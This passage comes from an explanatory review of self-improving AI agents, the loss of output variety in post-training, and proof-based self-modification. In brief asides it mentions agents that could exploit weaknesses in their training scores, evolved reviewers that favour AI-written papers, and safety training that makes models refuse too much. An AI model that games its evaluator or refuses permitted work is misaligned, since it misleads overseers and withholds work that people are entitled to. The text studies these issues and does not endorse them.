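The improvement in paper review looks larger than it is because the initial agent scored 0.0 by answering in the wrong format. In one run, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so blind guessing should score about 0.5. An existing hand-written reviewer scored 0.630 on the test. Going from guessing to 0.710 is a real improvement, but much of the gain from zero came from learning to answer in the right format.

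The low scores with a frozen meta agent also need careful interpretation. The researchers deliberately started with a very basic meta agent, and when it was frozen, most runs never got past the formatting problem. The hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine also had a fixed diagnosis step, but people had rewritten that step for the new tasks, and the system reached 0.590. How much a fixed component limits performance therefore depends heavily on how well it suits the task.

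Hyperagents scored higher than the customised system on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only five runs each, this is weak evidence that the two perform equally well. If the significance test was paired, it could reach the usual 0.05 threshold only if it was one-sided and the same system scored higher in all five pairs.

The robots' behaviour suggests a difference between hyperagents and the customised system that the median scores partly hide. A reward for torso height produces a robot that stands as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Jumping scores higher, but the robot has to lower its torso first. Hyperagents almost always found rewards that led to jumping. The customised system often got stuck at standing tall, and its median score was also 0.348.

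The editable meta agent brought no clear benefit in coding, a task the original Darwin Gödel Machine already suited. Hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 0.142 to 0.307 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Hyperagents matched the earlier system's progress without a diagnosis step designed for coding, which saves human work.

All these scores measure performance, so they give some idea of how much a fixed meta agent limits discovery, but they don't measure how much safety the designers give up by freeing it. The fixed evaluator doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for predicting past conference decisions will also learn the reviewers' biases. They kept the final test tasks away from the agents, which prevents direct leaks, but an agent could still exploit weaknesses in the training scores.

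### Did the agents learn how to improve?

To test whether the meta agents had learned anything general, the researchers took agents from finished runs on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They measured imp@50, which is how much the best of 50 newly generated task agents improves on the starting one. They kept the meta agent frozen so the score would reflect what it had already learned.

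| What they transferred | Median imp@50 over five runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine, tested in the same way, had an imp@50 of 0.0. This is the best evidence that an editable meta agent can acquire a useful general skill. The transferred meta agents had built a memory of what had worked and tools to record scores across generations. One such memory included a note that the latest paper reviewer was accepting 94% of papers and that its accuracy had fallen to 52% because of an earlier overcorrection. The meta agent then rewrote the instructions with explicit grounds for rejection.

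But the initial mathematics grader also scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so a meta agent that had learned to check for such errors would gain a lot quickly. A hand-written grader scored 0.670 on the same test, higher than the transferred agents' 0.630. When the researchers let the meta agent keep changing for 200 iterations, a fresh start led to a score of 0.610 and a transferred start led to 0.640, but the difference was not significant. Experience from earlier tasks seems to help most at the beginning.

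Starting from the hand-written grader and a transferred meta agent, the system raised accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. This gain is smaller than the others but more convincing, because the starting point already worked.

### Where later systems draw the boundary

Two systems from 2026 free other parts. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets its evaluators change, and Dream-RSI lets a search revise its rule for choosing where to look next. Dream-RSI searches mainly for better programs and mathematical constructions, and does not change the agent that writes them.

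| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Dream-RSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Task agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Editable | Editable | Editable | Fixed |
| Method of proposing changes | Diagnosis fixed, self-editing code editable | Editable | Editable | Fixed |
| Rule for choosing what to build on | Fixed | Fixed, except in a side experiment | Fixed | Editable |
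| Rules for storing earlier versions | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Evaluator | Fixed | Fixed | Learned judges replaceable, tests and reference labels fixed | Fixed |

### Freeing the selection rule

The side experiment with Hyperagents started from random parent selection and let the agents rewrite that rule. In every run, they soon arrived at versions of a standard method called the upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to each candidate's score:

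$$\text{score} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n+1}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of children the candidate already has, $N$ is the total number of children, and $c$ sets the weight given to exploration. A candidate with few children gets a larger bonus, so the search keeps returning to lines it has explored little.

Averaged over paper review and robotics, the median test score was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the researchers' formula. None of the differences was significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap between the editable rule and their formula to the complexity and sensitivity of the rules the agents wrote. The experiment gives no evidence that the researchers' formula limited the system, but it doesn't rule that out, since the agents started from random selection and never had the chance to improve the formula.

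The fixed formula can still be a poor guide to which agents will have good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 successor to the Darwin version, instead pools the test results of each agent and all its descendants, and favours parents whose groups do well. Ren and colleagues trace the system's name to Huxley's term for such a group, a clade. Suppose agent A solves five of ten tasks and its two children solve one and two, while agent B solves three and its children solve five and six. A's clade has a success rate of 8/30 and B's has 14/30, so the system favours B as a parent despite its lower individual score. People wrote this rule and the agents can't change it, so designers can make room for stepping stones without letting the system rewrite its own selection rule.

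*Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the search rule change. Testing a new rule usually requires a long search that uses a lot of compute. Dream-RSI avoids this by saving every attempt from earlier searches, with its score, in a branching record. It then tests a candidate rule on that record, where the rule chooses which branches to follow and when to stop, without any new calls to the model that writes the programs. The system rewards rules that reach good results in few attempts, and uses the best one in the next live search.

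The main comparison was with a version of the system that kept its starting rule throughout. On four tasks that involved writing fast code for graphics processors, the changing rule either matched the fixed one with 1.8 to 2.4 times fewer attempts or produced code that ran 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast with a similar number of attempts. On three mathematical problems, it did slightly better on one, tied on one and did slightly worse on one. On a statistics problem, it found programs that were faster on average and needed about 40% fewer attempts. With one of the two language models, however, the whole gain in average speed came from one large dataset, and the programs were slower on the other five.

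These results are more encouraging than those of the Hyperagents experiment, at least for efficiency. Dream-RSI started from a rule designed by people, and it could test many alternatives with little compute. But replay is biased because it can return only results that earlier searches recorded. A rule therefore gets credit for finding known successes faster, but none for trying a branch that earlier searches never extended. The live searches partly correct this by adding new branches to the record.

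Past experience can also narrow a search more directly. When Zheng and colleagues summarised earlier attempts as advice in the model's prompt, final performance on one of the graphics tasks dropped with both the fixed and the changing rule. They suggest that the advice, though only a soft bias, constrained exploration.

### Freeing the evaluator

Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues think the fixed tasks and evaluator may be the cause. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) tests part of that idea. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do too.

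The system divides its search into periods. Within each period, one frozen evaluator judges all the task agents that depend on it, while the search also develops rival evaluators. At the end of the period, the system compares the rivals with the current evaluator on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as mathematical proofs graded by humans. A rival takes over only if it does better. When one does, the system erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because mixing scores from two standards would make them meaningless.

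The fixed examples limit how far the evaluators can drift. If the system's estimate of each evaluator's accuracy is within $\eta$ of the truth, then at each replacement

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta,$$

where $Q$ is the true score on the fixed examples. With estimates accurate to two percentage points, a replacement can be at most four points worse than the evaluator it replaces. The guarantee covers only what those examples measure.

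The baseline combined Hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule and kept the evaluators frozen. Both it and the Red Queen system used GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. At low reasoning effort, the model passed 68.8% of the held-out tasks in a standard minimal agent, 75.0% in the baseline's best agent and 82.1% in the Red Queen system's best agent. At high effort, the figures were 83.0%, 82.1% and 85.7%. When the model could reason for longer, the Red Queen system's gain over the minimal agent shrank and the baseline's disappeared.

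Both systems used executable tests to judge the code. The Red Queen system also used a code reviewer that improved during the search, so we can't tell from the comparison with the baseline whether having a second source of feedback or having one that improved mattered more.

In paper writing, the Red Queen system had no objective test to rely on. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of its papers, against 21.8% of the baseline's for a similar amount of search. One reviewer came from the Red Queen system, but the gain doesn't depend on that reviewer alone, since another, evolved in the earlier Hyperagents work, accepted 43% of the system's papers and 12% of the baseline's. The strictest reviewer accepted 2% and 1%. No human reviewer saw the papers. In proof writing, both systems scored 3.73 out of 7 when compared at the most similar amounts of search.

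A frozen evaluator also keeps its flaws. The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The system then developed a reviewer that accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. But people chose the direction of the correction, and the reward treated all the collected papers as ones to reject, whatever their quality.

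## Does the language model inside the system narrow the search?

The Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents, the Red Queen Gödel Machine and Dream-RSI all keep the weights of their language models fixed. The model writes each new agent or program that these systems test. If it rarely produces a certain kind of idea, ideas of that kind will rarely reach the archive, however well the system chooses parents and scores results.

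A model's habits come from its training. Engineers first train it to predict text, which produces a base model, and then use post-training to make it useful. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training then makes it favour the kinds of answers that people or other models rated more highly. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to maths problems, and rewards the correct ones. Each of these steps can improve the answers but also make them more alike.

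### How a reward narrows the output

Training a model only to maximize average reward doesn't protect variety, because if two answers earn the same reward, a model that always gives the first does as well as one that alternates. The answer the model samples more often also gets reinforced more often, which makes it even more common. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps falling during this kind of training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loss of variety in several areas of reinforcement learning, even where many solutions earn nearly equal rewards.

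Engineers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective is then

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability, and $R(y)$ is the reward. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Maximising $J$ while keeping the probabilities summed to one gives

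$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total one. Dividing this formula for one answer by the same formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(R(A)-R(B))/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives a conventional answer A 90% of the time and an unusual answer B 10% of the time. The table shows how often an ideally trained model would give B.

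| Rewards | Strong penalty, β = 0.1 | Weak penalty, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B equal | 10% | 10% |
| A higher by 0.1 | 3.9% | 0.0005% |
| B higher by 0.1 | 23% | 99.96% |

When the rewards are equal, B stays at 10% however strong the penalty is. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is usual in maths training, where every correct answer earns the same reward. Training therefore doesn't make a rare correct method more likely relative to a common one. Even when B earns a higher reward, a strong penalty can keep it in the minority. In this example, B becomes the more common answer only if $\beta$ is below about 0.046.

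A weak penalty favors the better answer, but it also nearly eliminates any answer that scores slightly worse, even though a gap of 0.1 could easily be an error in the reward. At $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, that gap changes the odds by a factor of more than $10^{43}$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents collapse because the ideal solution gives some probability to every answer that the reference model allows. This is mathematically correct, but a search that takes a few thousand samples won't find an answer with a probability of one in $10^{43}$.

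Experiments confirm that the penalty doesn't reliably preserve useful variety. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares it with replay, which retrains the model on varied correct solutions it found earlier. At $\beta=0.3$, a small model trained with the penalty kept far more variety on one task and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts, against 79.7% with replay. On another task, the penalty cut the success rate to 20.7%, against 81.6% with replay. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* suggests that staying close to the reference model helps when that model is already capable but hinders learning when it is weak, which may explain such mixed results.

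Designers can also change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to good answers that the reference model rarely gives, just large enough to offset their lower probability under that model. Someone still has to decide which answers are good enough for the bonus. In the example with equal rewards and $\beta=0.1$, B would need a bonus of about 0.22 to become as common as A. GX-Chen and colleagues report that their method improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that design chemicals.

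### How much variety do trained models lose?

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) recounts early findings that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied and that essays people wrote with InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, had less varied content. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Slocum and colleagues that preference training with a KL penalty can amplify majority preferences.

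In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of model-request pairs. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Swapping in another model is one way to test whether the first was limiting a search, but these results suggest the replacement may limit it in similar ways. The same problem could affect systems that use a language model to judge which results are interesting.

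The figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request normally are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after allowing for this baseline, but a comparison with human answers is still missing.

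Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors. The rest included dozens of rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier. Changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety. At least some of the narrowing therefore comes from a model's default output, and the designer of a search can prompt for something different.

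Comparisons between finished models can't show which stage of training made their answers alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) investigated this using Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from every stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect on variety as a percentage of the base model's variety.

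| Version | Imitating examples | Preference training | Verifiable rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, trained only with rewards | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of variety came from imitation. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models, and its answers came to resemble theirs. Instruct learned from more sources and lost less variety at that stage, even though it started from a copy of Think whose answers were already less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* likewise finds that imitation can raise or lower variety, depending on the model and the data.

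Some of the lost variety was worthless because it came from wrong answers, which can differ from one another in many ways. RL-Zero models solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained, and 57% to 64% remained on maths, but less than 10% remained on one coding test. In creative writing, where no answer is correct, automated judges preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the trained models' stories were much more alike. The trained models are therefore better suited to someone who wants one story than to a search that needs many different starting points.

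### Can reinforcement learning find solutions the base model couldn't?

A search can draw many answers and keep the best, so a model that succeeds rarely may still be useful. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the score for a test is the average over its problems.

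On a test with two problems, a base model might solve the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second. Its pass@1 would then have risen from 15.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 would have fallen from 96% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led the trained model by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

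To check whether base models had guessed the right numbers, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems. For 24 of the 25 problems that the base model solved, at least one solution had sound reasoning. Adding a weak KL penalty to the training left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, increased the range of problems a model could solve.

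Supporters of longer training argue that reinforcement learning can do more than favour what the base model can already do. In 2025, work on a method called ProRL reported that prolonged training enlarged the set of problems the model could solve. When scores stalled or dropped during a long run described in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), engineers replaced the reference model with the current model, reset the optimiser's state and continued training.

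The formula for the ideal solution raises B's probability from 10% to 23% in the first round if B's reward is 0.1 higher than A's and $\beta=0.1$. If each new model becomes the reference for the next round, B's probability rises to 45% in the second round and 69% in the third. Three full rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty a third as strong. Resets can therefore help a rare, better answer overtake a common one, but designers who rely on the penalty to keep a model close to a version known to be safe would lose that protection.

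In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can make real gains even as its pass@256 score falls. Training usually draws eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 for that problem at almost exactly 100%. Further training on the problem can't raise that score, but it can keep making the model's answers more alike. In their experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 on two maths tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

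During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is good evidence that the choice of training problems matters, but weaker evidence of new abilities, because a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem would still fail it 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

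*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that such training also has a practical difficulty, because a model that fails every attempt at a problem has no success to learn from. The paper proposes a curriculum to get past the base model's limit.

The most recent results favour the sceptics. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models with their predecessors from before reinforcement learning and divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts. The first part comes from finishing within the length limit more often, the second from answering correctly more often when the model does finish, and the third from solving problems that the predecessor got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting problems that only the predecessor solved, the third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test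 sets. On physics problems, the whole gain of ProRL's second version came from finishing within the length limit more often.

Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up after further attempts or a reading of the solutions. The models had at most 32 billion weights, and all had learned to reason at length before this training. The findings may not apply to the largest models or to much longer training.

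### What do the mathematical discoveries of 2026 show?

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than $n$. The model constructed arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for a fixed $\delta$ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014, which means the lower bound on pairs per point rises by about 1% each time the number of points doubles.

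OpenAI (2026) describes testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model had no special training for mathematics and no added program for searching through proof strategies. Its proof for one of the problems uses algebraic number theory, which mathematicians had not expected to help there. Thomas Bloom, quoted in The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, notes that a human would also have had to bet against Erdős's opinion and spend serious time on a disproof. Even if training had narrowed the model's output, the model could still pursue an unpopular idea.

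An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) argues that the proof cleverly combined existing ideas but introduced no new technique. If so, the proof fits Yang's results better than it first appears to. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, each of a familiar kind. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the proof about twice in ten billion attempts, while one that gets each right 99% of the time succeeds in more than a third. Training that only makes a model more reliable can therefore let it prove a new theorem. The base model could arguably have found the proof already, but only with an impractical number of attempts.

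In November, OpenAI published a proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4. The exponent describes how the work of multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ grids of numbers grows with $n$, and the textbook method has an exponent of 3. An internal model had found methods approaching 9/4 in October, and the November paper gives a proof that no method can do better. Mediafax reports in *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* that the computer check of the proof, in a system called Lean, covers methods that don't use division, while the paper states the result more broadly. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the proof starts from networks that check a list for repeated entries. A lower exponent would make it possible to compress many such networks into one.

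Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed that the argument also includes a new lower bound on the number of logic gates needed to check a list for repeats. OpenAI had not announced the bound, and Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports Zamir's view that it is unclear whether anyone on the team had noticed it.

These discoveries show that trained models can do more than repeat what people already know. They don't settle the pass@k dispute, because OpenAI has not released the models or their base versions for outsiders to compare. Its account of the unit distance proof omits the training rewards and the number of attempts before the first success, though the company later measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing time. For the matrix result, the model had worked on the lower bound since the October release, according to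 a post quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAIが57年来の数学の難問「行列乗算はどこまで効率化できるのか」に決着をつける論文を公開* (2026), which suggests weeks of effort on one target. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that they had trained an earlier model for the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad with reinforcement learning and had also given it more time to think.

Repeated trials on a publicly available model give better evidence about variety, though only for one problem. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) gave the model a conjecture that people had recently disproved, which held that a large set of numbers must have very many distinct sums or very many distinct products. Huang's prompts asked for a plan, a proof and a review, and contained nothing specific to the problem. Seven of eight trials produced a correct disproof. The seven proofs were diverse, and some avoided the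 main device used in earlier constructions.

However, famous successes are a selected sample. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests recent GPT models on 200 randomly chosen conjectures. Among the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed an automated review, the researchers classed about 60% as off-the-shelf and the rest as standard constructions. Some only exploited a condition missing from the conjecture's wording. A simple counterexample still settles a conjecture, so these results are better evidence of how the models usually work than of the best they can do.

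More attempts and less scaffolding may also help. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that a minimal agent settled 147 of 492 conjectures about number sequences at \$50 each, and estimates that it would settle about 216 at \$200 each. The agent settled over three times as many as another group's earlier evolutionary search, though better language models may explain part of the difference.

### Is safety training to blame?

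None of these measurements isolates the effect of safety training. Yue and colleagues rewarded their maths models only for correct answers, and the models' range still narrowed. Olmo 3 lost most of its variety while training to imitate examples. Narrow output alone therefore does not show that safety training has gone too far.

Safety training often works through the same kind of reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a single reward that credits helpful answers and penalises violations of a safety policy according to severity. If a model's output becomes less varied after such training, either part of the reward could be the cause.

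In principle, a safety penalty can remove harmful ideas without suppressing harmless ones. Suppose a reference model proposes a harmful design 50% of the time, a conventional harmless one 45% of the time and an unusual harmless one 5% of the time. A large penalty on the harmful design removes it, and the others rise to 90% and 10%. But suppose the safety scorer also subtracts 0.05 from the unusual design's score because it looks unfamiliar. With $\beta=0.01$, that design's share falls below 0.1%. How much the penalty hinders discovery therefore depends heavily on how accurately the reward separates harmful proposals from unfamiliar ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* notes that pushing too hard on harmlessness makes models refuse too much, which could rule out whole lines of search in a field such as computer security.

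A more direct way to estimate how much safety training narrows a search would be to compare a normal model with one that never learned to refuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes such a version of GPT-4o. Its developers filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the training examples, then rewarded the model for answering every request. The researchers used it to study how harmful behaviour spreads after training on incorrect answers, and didn't measure the variety of its solutions. A test of this could give both versions the same harmless design tasks and compare how many distinct good solutions each finds.

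## Can a system be limited to changes it can prove beneficial?

Most of the agents described so far decide whether to keep a change by testing it, but a good test result can come from luck or cheating. The Gödel machine, the theoretical design that the Darwin Gödel Machine is named after, instead requires a proof that the change is beneficial.

### How the Gödel machine works

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer whose starting program has two parts. One part interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs about the machine itself.

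The designers supply the axioms from which these proofs start. The axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what the starting program is, which events bring rewards or costs, and whatever the designers know about the environment, including probabilities. They also define the utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

$$u(s,Env)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\;s,Env\right].$$

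Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, $t$ is the present step and $T$ is the last one. The utility function also takes into account the time spent searching for proofs.

The proof searcher tries out many small programs that write proofs. Such a program can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record an observed part of the memory as a fact, so it can't slip in an invalid step. It can also write down a proposed rewrite. The machine runs the rewrite once a proof ends in a theorem of the form

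$$u(\text{run the rewrite now}) > u(\text{carry on with the present program}).$$

The new program may replace everything, even the proof searcher, except a few items that belong to the hardware, such as the clock.

The right-hand side includes the value of anything the present program might find later, because that program would keep looking for other rewrites. Schmidhuber gives an example in which this value is easy to bound. Suppose pressing a lever earns one point per step, the axioms imply that nothing earns more, and the machine is in a long set-up phase that earns nothing. With 1,000 steps left, pressing the lever from now on earns 1,000 points, while any plan that waits ten steps earns at most 990. The machine can prove this without knowing what else the search would have found. In an open-ended setting, the maximum value of later discoveries is unknown, so a rewrite usually has to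 leave the search for them intact, and the machine has to prove that it does.

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", but only in the sense that, if the axioms are consistent, running the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite or end up with the best possible program. Consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world, so the machine may validly prove from them that a bad change is beneficial.

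The Gödel machine counts reward over its whole lifetime, so it can accept a change that makes it worse for a while if it can prove that later gains will make up for the loss. A system that requires every change to raise its score would reject such a change. But it is usually impossible to know in advance that a change will lead to later improvements, as some harmful mutations did in Covert's digital organisms.

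### Trusting a successor

A rewrite that leaves the proof search running creates a successor that will make its own changes. To approve the rewrite, the machine needs some reason to conclude that those later changes will be good. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 makes this difficult.

Write $\Box\varphi$ for "the system can prove $\varphi$". A system trusts itself about $\varphi$ if it can prove $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, meaning that if it can prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. Löb's theorem holds for any proof system $T$ that includes ordinary arithmetic:

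$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi\to\varphi,\ \text{then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself except when it already knows the answer.

The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then $\varphi$". Suppose the system can prove that if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true. If $\psi$ is provable, the system can also prove that it is provable, and the two together give a proof of $\varphi$. By the assumption, $\varphi$ is then true. The system has shown that if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$. This is $\psi$ itself, so the system has proved $\psi$, and $\varphi$ follows. When $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

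Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved an action safe, and it is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent would like to prove, for every possible action, that if the successor proves the action safe, then the action is safe. If both use the same proof system, the agent must prove that its own system's safety proofs can be trusted. By Löb's theorem, the agent can do this only for actions it can already prove safe itself.

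Checking every action in advance would defeat the purpose of building a smarter successor. Fallenstein and Soares start from the principle that an agent able to predict such a successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. They call reasoning about smarter successors Vingean reflection, in a report summarised in *New report* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls agents that approve successors very similar to themselves "tiling", because each agent and its successors form a repeating pattern. The difficulty of building a tiling agent that relies on proofs is known as the Löbian obstacle.

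The obstacle affects the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the benefit of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But a faster searcher helps only if the rewrites it finds are good, and the machine can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine can't prove from those axioms.

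### Ways round the obstacle

A system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, let $T_1$ add the axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, and let $T_2$ do the same for $T_1$. An agent that uses $T_2$ can approve a successor that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$, but the chain ends there. A project on Reservoir, the package index for the proof checker Lean, includes a machine-checked example of one such step, in which an extended theory proves the consistency of a base theory that can't prove its own.

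Other approaches let the agent assume that its successors will do their job, which can lead to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, no matter when. It reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will get the button pressed, so it doesn't need to press it today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) reports that a system using probabilities instead of proofs ran into almost the same paradox. According to MIRI's summary of that paper, naive designs in one formal model either put off an important task forever or can't justify even obviously safe rewrites. A later essay, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, says that two constructions avoid both failures, though researchers don't regard either as definitive.

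Giving up certainty may help more. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a method for making revisable estimates, instead of proofs, could plausibly trust itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves, and offers two that don't. An agent using any of these approaches could approve its successor, but with less assurance than a proof gives.

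Designers can also limit what the system may change. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. In the approach described by Amin (2026), extensions to a program come with proofs, and a small checker called a kernel admits or rejects them. The designers trust the kernel, so the system doesn't have to verify its own soundness. The Löbian obstacle would return only if the system tried to replace the kernel, so a designer who is willing to keep the kernel fixed loses little.

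### Rice's theorem and improvements that can't be proved

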